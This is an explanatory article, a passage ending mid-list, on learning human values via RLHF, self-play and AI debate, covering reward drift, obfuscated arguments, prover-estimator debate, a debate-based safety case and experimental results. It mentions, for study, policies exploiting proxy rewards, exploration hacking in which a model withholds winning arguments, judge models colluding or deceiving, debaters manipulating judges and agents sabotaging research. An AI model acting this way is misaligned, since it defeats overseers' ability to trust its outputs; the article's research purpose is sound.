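# Learning human values through debate and self-play without ground truth, and how learned values drift

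## What it means to learn values without an answer key

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make systems infer human values from data and act on them. Most of the data has come from people, who choose between answers, correct them or write better ones. Several newer proposals need less human data. In these, a system refines its value judgements by arguing or competing with copies of itself, or by training on its own verdicts. Programs that learned board games by playing themselves reached superhuman strength, but the rules of those games determine who won. Questions of value have no such rules, so it matters where the standard used in training comes from and whether it changes over time.

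Researchers do not agree on what they are trying to learn. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential work in the field, finds that they often pursue "value alignment" without specifying what they mean by human values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a usable working definition, which is roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. This definition does not provide *ground truth*, meaning an answer key that is independent of the system being trained and can be used to score its outputs. Arithmetic has ground truth, but values have at best an *outside reference*, which is any information about what people value that enters training from outside the model, such as human verdicts, human text or written principles.

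### Learning from human comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Researchers treat each response as an action and call the model's probability distribution a *policy*, written π(y | x). Training a policy requires a reward, but there is no formula for scoring responses to most of what people ask a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead derives the reward from people's comparisons of responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to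 each prompt. To predict these rankings, the team trained a *reward model*, a second network that outputs a single number r for a response. Finally, the team trained the policy to produce responses with a high r.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding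 ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The comparisons show which answer people like better, but not whether either is any good.

The fitted r is a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for what the developers care about, and it is reliable only on responses resembling those that people compared. A policy that maximises r alone may exploit its errors. That is the reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, for the *KL penalty*, a cost on moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model π_ref, often the one from the imitation step. The policy then maximises

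average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed the trade in a test with a known reward: the further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

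The exact solution to this objective makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty therefore determines how far a given difference in reward can move the policy. But it measures distance from an earlier model, whose values may also be wrong, and it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

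In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) expressed the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. This lets developers train the policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. The standard still comes from the people who made those choices.

Human labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. They matched their hired labellers in only 38% of cases on sentiment and 46% on summaries. They attributed the disagreement to the lack of "unambiguous ground truth", especially for pairs of similar texts. Their summarising model also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and they suspected that some labellers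 used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A policy may therefore learn the labellers' shortcuts. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned their model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

A language model can also do the comparing. Developers give it a written rubric and it picks the better answer, so the rubric is the main human contribution at that stage. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as "only weak supervision from humans". A *judge* is the person or model that scores an output or picks a winner. In self-judging algorithms, a model's own scores, votes or confidence serve as its reward. The loop is *closed* when the model produces both the outputs and the scores, and no new outside reference enters after the start.

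### Why self-play works in Go

*Self-play* is training in which a model's opponent or partner is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Its best-known success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned from random play, given only the rules. For each board position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the game's result. The program uses these outputs to search likely continuations and choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to score the final position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the move probabilities towards the search's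 choices, and the updated network plays the next games.

Within 24 hours, this produced superhuman play in all three games. AlphaZero did not lose a single game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the chess program that had won the 2016 computer championship.

A copy of the learner is a good enough opponent here because it matches the learner's strength at every stage and neither player can influence the scoring. Both copies may share a mistaken belief about a position, but the game's result, z, does not depend on that belief, and a run of losses can correct it. Nobody had to explain what good play is, either. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from records of games and later from self-play. People cannot write down what makes an act good either, but ethics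 has no equivalent of z.

Suppose two copies of a model debate whether to tell a dying friend that his treatment has failed, when he has not asked. One might argue that he needs to settle his affairs and say his goodbyes, the other that he should be left to enjoy his few remaining calm weeks. Unlike a board game, the debate has no rules that determine who won, so a judge has to decide. If the judge is a third copy, it will pick the argument that best fits the leanings all three copies share. Further rounds would make the model better at winning before that judge, but could leave a mistake common to all the copies uncorrected. A human judge would provide an outside reference, which is the idea behind the debate game, where two systems argue and a person decides.

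### Three things "no ground truth" can mean

Some questions have correct answers that are hard to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of whether a particular injury counts as medical malpractice, which may depend on more detailed knowledge of medicine and law than the person answering has. Designing the best transit system for a city is harder still, because the computation exceeds what anyone can do unaided. In cases like the malpractice one, developers could still build a partial answer key by paying a panel of specialists to settle a sample of questions, then use it to measure how often a cheaper judge is wrong.

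In the case of the dying friend, money cannot supply the missing answer. Someone may at first want to spare him the truth, then change her mind on hearing how other patients felt about not being told, and change it again on remembering how he took earlier bad news. One could define the right answer as the one she would give if others had pointed out her biases, she had all the relevant knowledge, and she could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this end state *reflective equilibrium*, and nobody has ever observed it. Researchers can watch a person reflect for a while, but they cannot check a model's guess about where she would end up. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* itself treats it as unclear whether the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of reasoning and other processes.

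There may also be no single answer to find. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount may be at least half in one community and something else in another. A researcher can find the local norm by asking participants how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return. Some disagreements would presumably outlast any amount of reflection. The same paper recommends that a system which recognises such a disagreement choose an action that is reasonable on either side, or hold back and let people deliberate further. Holding back is often safe, but it helps less at the bedside, where saying nothing is one of the two disputed options.

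More expert labour helps with the malpractice case but does little for the trust game. Norms for that game differ between communities, and a larger pool of labellers from several communities would only average them.

### Is there a target at all?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing about Google DeepMind's work on human oversight of AI, treat humans as by definition the source of information about human values. Something is a human value only if people hold it, and an AI system's action accords with human values only if people would find it desirable under the best conditions for judging. The team accepts that people misstate their own values under time pressure or for lack of expertise, and it wants to improve their answers through deliberation, varied cultural backgrounds and AI assistance.

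A commenter on their post objected that human answers shift with context, and that people sometimes reject their own earlier answers when asked about them. He added that a good enough predictor could work out what a committee of humans would decide without the committee ever meeting. The team asked in reply how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without some human input to test it. That seems right, and it means people are still needed to check the system, but it leaves open which of their conflicting answers should count.

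*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, goes further and denies that there is a fixed set of human values to learn. It points out that small changes in context can change what people consider right. For example, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but usually not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. The post argues that for any list of values, a situation will come up in which people would think it right to act against one of them. People still manage to behave well without a complete ethics, so a machine might learn to pick the value that fits the situation. The post describes several procedures for doing so.

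The party example is too weak to support the conclusion. A complicated but fixed rule can give different verdicts in different circumstances, and a large network can represent such a rule. The point about change over time is harder to answer. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* says that people's values "productively evolve" as they meet new situations. If so, a perfect record of today's values would gradually go out of date.

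The usual training methods assume a steadier target than this. Rafailov and colleagues openly assume that a latent reward function, which nobody can access, generates people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds a further assumption behind both RLHF and DPO, that aligning a system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible. Neither assumption has to be true for the methods to produce a helpful chatbot, but both matter more once a system trains for many rounds on a reward that people fitted only once.

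### Why use AI as the supervisor, and what can drift

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, and they get worse as the work gets harder to follow. Bridgers and colleagues give this as the reason for research on AI raters, on assistants that point out flaws to human raters, and on ways to combine human and AI judgement. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's former Superalignment team, already writing in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The article also says that if models shape their successors, blind spots could pass down and compound until models that were told to check work carefully are instead told to make it look carefully checked.

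Two different things can drift in such a process. *Reward drift* is a growing gap, over training, between the score that the loop assigns and an independent measure of the same quality. At training step t the gap is

gap(t) = average score from the loop − average independent measure

with both averages over responses from the policy as it stands at step t. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports the growing kind in models that reward themselves, where errors in the reward accumulated and leaned more and more towards giving credit for wrong outputs. A constant gap is a bias and not a drift. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model's score served as the reward for a small language model, and the gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 through all 100 training steps, so the judge was slightly stingy throughout. The experimenters could establish this because they had an answer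 key, which the judge had never seen. On a question of value they would have needed fresh human verdicts in its place, with all the disagreement those bring.

*Value drift* is a change, over training, in the value judgements that a model expresses or acts on, without new human information to justify it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly, for any shift in expressed values during training, including shifts caused by human examples. Their measure works for both senses. They ask a model many questions on a topic such as immigration, use another model to estimate the probability that each answer is supporting, neutral or opposing, and average the probabilities for each stance. The *drift magnitude* is the difference in a stance's average between two points in training, so a model whose average probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.45 has drifted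 by 0.15 on that stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifier's verdicts by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

Either drift can occur without the other. A policy may learn to flatter a judge while its stances on immigration stay the same. If policy and judge are one model and its values shift, the scores shift along with the answers, so the loop's own records may show nothing unusual. A change is harder to assess when it might be an improvement. A woman who thinks for another week about her dying friend may change her mind without learning any new facts, and most people would call that reflection. Researchers who propose self-play hope for something similar from a model. But its scores would rise in the same way if its values had merely drifted, so telling the two apart requires a judgment from outside the loop.

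## How debate turns arguments into a training signal

Debate is one way to get a judgement from outside the loop, and it is meant to work even when the person judging could not have answered the question alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell which side argued better. Jurors with no medical training do something like this when two medical experts disagree.

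### The rules of the game

The debaters, Alice and Bob, can be two copies of one model. A single debate goes like this:

1. Both receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner receives a reward, and the loser receives an equal penalty.

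The judge follows written instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing whoever said "the most useful true thing". Reinforcement learning then makes the winner's statements more probable in similar debates and the loser's less probable. The verdict covers the whole exchange, so the model has to learn over many debates which sort of statement tends to win. As in AlphaZero's self-play, each player faces an opponent of about its own strength. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its answer at step 2.

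A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players whenever both seemed honest, but two copies of a model could then agree on a consistent lie. Under the zero-sum rule, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. He also has no assigned side, so he can give the same answer as Alice and defend it better.

Whether this rewards honesty depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the authors hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting. One rule makes it more likely to hold. A debater wins by refuting a single statement, even if the opponent made several, so a liar has to defend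 every statement. Human judges may find this rule unnatural, though. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the other.

### The holiday example

The paper's main illustration is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would at first side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge must not stop as soon as she feels certain, because she would have picked Bali before hearing about the passport and Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

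Suppose Alice, on her second turn, drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii. She loses even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob's reply, Bali, was good enough to beat Alaska. The rule is harsh, but it gives Alice a reason to open with the best destination. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any other opening by naming somewhere better. With perfect play, two statements are enough to find the best of thousands of destinations without showing the judge the full list.

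The judge's preference for warm weather is a matter of taste, unlike the passport delays, and a judge who loved glaciers might have given the opposite verdict on the same exchange. The training signal from debate therefore reflects what this judge prefers once she has heard about things she had overlooked. This is close to the working definition of values as choices corrected by reflection, with the debaters prompting the reflection.

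Alice could also argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an admission of ignorance, but only if the debater can justify it. To defeat Alice's argument, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. If judges accept such arguments too easily, debate stops producing answers, and developers will notice. They may not notice if judges are too reluctant to accept them, so that Bob can't win by pointing out that Alice should have admitted ignorance.

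The dying friend from the previous section is a harder case. Part of the dispute over whether to tell him is factual, such as whether he has unsettled affairs or how he took earlier bad news. The debaters could narrow each of these points down to something a relative could confirm. But the judge would still have to weigh his chance to say goodbye against a few calm weeks. That question doesn't break down into smaller ones, and she may find it as hard after the debate as before. Debate works best when the final claim is much easier to judge than the original question, which is true here only of the factual part.

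Irving and colleagues recognised that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in pictures yet doubt it for complex moral questions. They asked whether an argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were initially wrong. One test they proposed uses questions on which people's unaided answers are biased, and measures whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one step to two or three. OpenAI's web summary, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), listed value-laden questions among the tests still to run.

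### The complexity analogy

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. They then ask which questions H can settle with different kinds of help. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

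| Help that the judge receives | Formula | Class of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | H(q) | P |
| One system offers a solution x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice offers x and Bob replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

A judge who only checks proposed solutions can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers come with a short proof. Ordinary training on human ratings corresponds to this row, because people score outputs they could not have produced. In the third row, Alice wins if she can find a statement x to which Bob has no successful reply. With optimal play over many turns, the same limited judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that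 PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat. After 100 halvings a single number remains, so the judge only has to do some arithmetic and test whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob never finds a false count.

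The debate is short because it follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so the players have to choose that path well. Bob must know which half is false, and finding out would require prime counts that no practical computer could produce. The theorem gets around this by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H judges the last claim correctly. If H would wrongly accept even one false claim, a skilled liar can steer the debate towards it and win.

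Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. OpenAI added that self-play had no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements. Training could also cycle. Both players might learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which would let a player that started lying again win.

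The theorem means something different on a question of value. A count of primes is right or wrong whatever H outputs, but in the case of the dying friend there is no independent answer to check the judge against, so the formula refers only to what the judge would accept. Perfect play then yields the verdict the judge would reach after hearing each side's best case. Any bias in the judge is part of H. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest majority votes, better instructions, and more weight for judges who do well on independent tests. Such tests can identify people who reason well about logic or science, but on moral questions people also disagree about who judges well.

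During debate training, the judge's verdict is the only outside reference. The model produces the answers, arguments and objections, and it chooses which point to dispute. The judge's instructions affect training only through how she applies them. Her choice between the two debaters, Alice and Bob, carries at most one bit, so even a long debate about a friend's last weeks adds very little human information to training. That bit may still be more useful than a snap rating, because the judge has heard objections she would not have thought of herself.

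### False arguments that nobody can refute

In 2020, researchers running debate experiments with people found a problem that the 2018 theorem had assumed away. Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that both players know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from number theory.

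Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number x is prime, when x is actually the product of two primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but no known fast procedure finds its two factors, and much of modern encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. If she is wrong, the smaller factor must lie below the square root of x, so she divides that range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that one of these ten claims is false, but he has to identify it to win, and he can only guess which one it is.

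If he guesses wrong, he is attacking a true claim, and Alice can defend it for the rest of the debate. If he guesses right, she divides that interval into ten smaller ones. If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, his chance of guessing right in all six rounds is one in a million. The judge sees Alice defend a series of true claims and declares her the winner.

If the judge distrusted long arguments, a dishonest Bob could attack a long but correct argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The trick also works outside arithmetic. An argument that a new hospital policy will help patients might rest on fifty estimates, each plausible on its own. An opponent with good reason to doubt the conclusion may still be unable to identify the bad estimate.

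### Writing everything out, or betting on the flaw

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate (2023), avoids the problem by dropping the step-by-step narrowing. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge, and an honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. But the complete argument can be very long. To defend a large change to a piece of software, a debater would have to document how and why every part works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. In the original game, the debaters could have gone straight to a specific dispute, such as which version of a library the company runs.

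Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, no longer has to pick the false one. He assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they hang together. Alice then chooses a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks this subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until the last claim is small enough for human judgement. In each round, Alice's reward has this form:

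reward = weight × bet × (result − Bob's probability)

Alice's bet is +1 if she thinks Bob's number is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, the result is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's next set of probabilities, so Alice also earns a reward for catching him being inconsistent. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

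In the large-number example, Bob first gives "x is prime" a probability of zero. When Alice lists her ten intervals, he says that exactly one of her claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His answers are consistent, because each claim then has a 90% chance of being true while the chance that all ten are true is still zero. Alice picks an interval and divides it again, and Bob gives each new claim 99%. If Alice bets that 99% is too low for one of these claims and the human judge checks it, she usually gains 0.01, but about one time in a hundred she loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know any better than Bob where the factor is.

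Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists for any fixed Alice. He can produce probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth on average, whatever her strategy. An honest Alice needs something more in order to win. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. The definition of stability uses a number ρ (rho):

if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε

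The paper illustrates this with medical research. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find a drug effective. Critics would have to overturn 100 of those 400 to remove the majority. If they pick the 100 at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, yet the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold is more fragile. A 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one fails, so ρ = 10.

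A true conclusion that depends on a fragile argument can therefore lose, even if Alice is honest. The authors accept this, since a protocol that let such arguments win would also let obfuscated ones win. Without stability, debate becomes less useful, but it still doesn't reward false claims. The authors also think people should distrust arguments that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. This is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but it may rule out more arguments in ethics, where people often argue that an act is permissible only if several conditions all hold, such as that the friend would want to know, could bear it, and still has time to benefit.

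An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead, and the theorem now relies on that definition.

The proof also gives developers a minimum payoff to monitor. With a breakdown d levels deep, an honest Alice who meets the conditions earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, and a much lower payoff indicates that training has failed. But this minimum can be tiny. For ρ = 4 and five levels it is 1/4,096, and Bob's errors have to lower his payoff by less than that. In the proof, the computation Bob needs grows with the inverse square of this margin. It also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but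 this refers to how the computation grows with the length of the question. These are upper limits, and real training might need far less, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

### What a developer would have to establish

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would look like for a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

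1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The main obstacle to the claim about best play is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might hold back a good objection he doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

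Human judgement matters most for the claim about wrong answers. Developers cannot check every answer directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, in which a judge considers the end of every possible branch of argument and counterargument. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process mostly arrives at the truth. For the process to do so, the systematic error in people's verdicts must be limited. If a model simulates those people, the differences between its verdicts and theirs must be limited too. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a bias that the debaters can exploit will not.

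To check the quality of human judgement, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with ground truth. They concede that people who judge well in those fields may not judge well on other questions. Where there is no ground truth, researchers could look for known biases, though people may also have biases that nobody has identified. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

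Their sketch explicitly leaves out questions that involve value judgements. They think the setting is safe enough partly because people should have less systematic bias about AI research than about other subjects. Better judges alone would not extend the argument to values, because "systematic error" means a consistent distance from the truth, and nobody can measure that distance in the case of the dying friend. Developers could still measure how far a verdict departs from what the same people conclude after long deliberation, but they would first have to defend using that conclusion as the standard.

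The sketch also doesn't address debaters who use one word in different senses in different subclaims, a gap that seems especially serious for moral arguments. "Harm" could mean distress in one part of an argument about the dying friend and lost opportunities in another, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch may miss the switch. Some debate protocols can expose it by letting a player cross-examine the opponent about earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

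Researchers disagree sharply about how much these gaps matter. In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, debated the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, records that Yudkowsky opened by arguing that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

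The safety case lends Yudkowsky's view some support. An institution would have to establish all four claims at once, and Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, say that a strong case is not yet possible. In 2018, Irving and colleagues also cited a much older concern of Yudkowsky's, that a capable system could talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. If so, a debater could manipulate the human judge's verdict.

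Irving's best reply is in his published work. The 2018 paper proposes keeping statements so short that manipulation would take many of them, which gives Bob time to win by pointing it out. The safety case sketch breaks the problem into separate claims that researchers can work on one at a time, and it assumes a system only slightly better than people. The work on obfuscated arguments shows this kind of progress, since the 2025 protocol addresses a specific failure that experiments had exposed. Such progress is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about institutions, because a company could have a sound protocol and still deploy a system before establishing the other claims.

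### When a model replaces the human judge

People cannot judge every debate that training requires. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that humans judge some debates and that a reward model learn to predict their verdicts and judge the rest. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Researchers could check the model by having people judge the same debates and comparing the verdicts.

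Using a predictor in place of a human judge saves a great deal of human time, but it means Alice and Bob train against a proxy reward. A human judge adds a new verdict with every debate, whereas once the predictor is trained, new human verdicts enter only if developers keep collecting them. An argument can now win because the predictor scores it highly, even if it would not persuade a person, and self-play makes such arguments more common. High agreement between the predictor and people on early debates is therefore weak evidence of agreement on later ones, so developers have to check it on recent debates.

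Buhl and colleagues consider the worse possibility that a capable judge model misrepresents human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. They suggest tests to show that the judge cannot deceive in this way, but they are unsure that this argument would hold for highly capable judges. It would be easier to trust a weaker judge not to deceive, but the system being judged could also fool it more easily.

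Developers could go further and use a third copy of the debaters as the judge, which would share their leanings. In their small 2018 experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on correctly labelled digits beforehand and kept it fixed. They warned that training it together with the debaters would assume knowledge of the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to do without. For a judge of moral questions, the nearest substitute for correct labels is human verdicts.

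## What debate experiments have found, on factual and on moral questions

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can count how often the judge picks the right side. An early experiment, in the 2018 paper that proposed debate, used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. First, one program named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing a pixel from the digit's strokes until the judge had seen six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the lying program had to pick real pixels that suggested the wrong digit.

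With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, although a win required beating all nine possible lies about the image. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

The players in this experiment did not learn. A search program chose each move by trying thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so the result shows what near-perfect play achieves, but not whether training can produce such play. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to the dark gap where one of its strokes should be.

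### Judging a story without reading it

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Two copies of a model defended opposite answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The researchers mainly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

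The table gives the share of right verdicts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study with a slightly broader set of questions, and the figure for this set is probably higher. Even so, debate brought people most of the way to the accuracy of someone who had read the text.

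Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Debaters arguing for the correct answer also gained more from the extra persuasiveness than those arguing for the wrong one. This is good evidence for debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least where a debater can settle a point with a quotation.

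### Where debate made little difference

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, as in the story experiment. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters and usually differed only in being a weaker model.

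Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on the three tasks based on an article, but only when the judge could not read the article. On the other six tasks, it gave a small advantage or none. Longer debates and various changes to the instructions made little difference. Kenton and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people debated questions about stories for one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

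They regard consultancy as a weak baseline, since the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. It adds that in experiments where people played the consultant, many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

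Kenton and colleagues also tested a variant in which the adviser chose which answer to defend, so it usually argued for the answer it rated as correct. When the adviser argued alone, judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and a few more of the right ones. This variant matters more for training, because a developer who rewarded a model for convincing judges without an opponent would reinforce whatever mistakes the model already made. Debate reduces this problem, but judges still accept some wrong answers.

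One proposed explanation for the modest results is that developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. If so, training the judge should help.

### Training the debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained both sides. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. Some of debate's earlier lead over consultancy may therefore have come from judges agreeing with consultants too readily.

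The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and it argued with copies of itself about the same kind of story question. Training worked like this:

1. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches.
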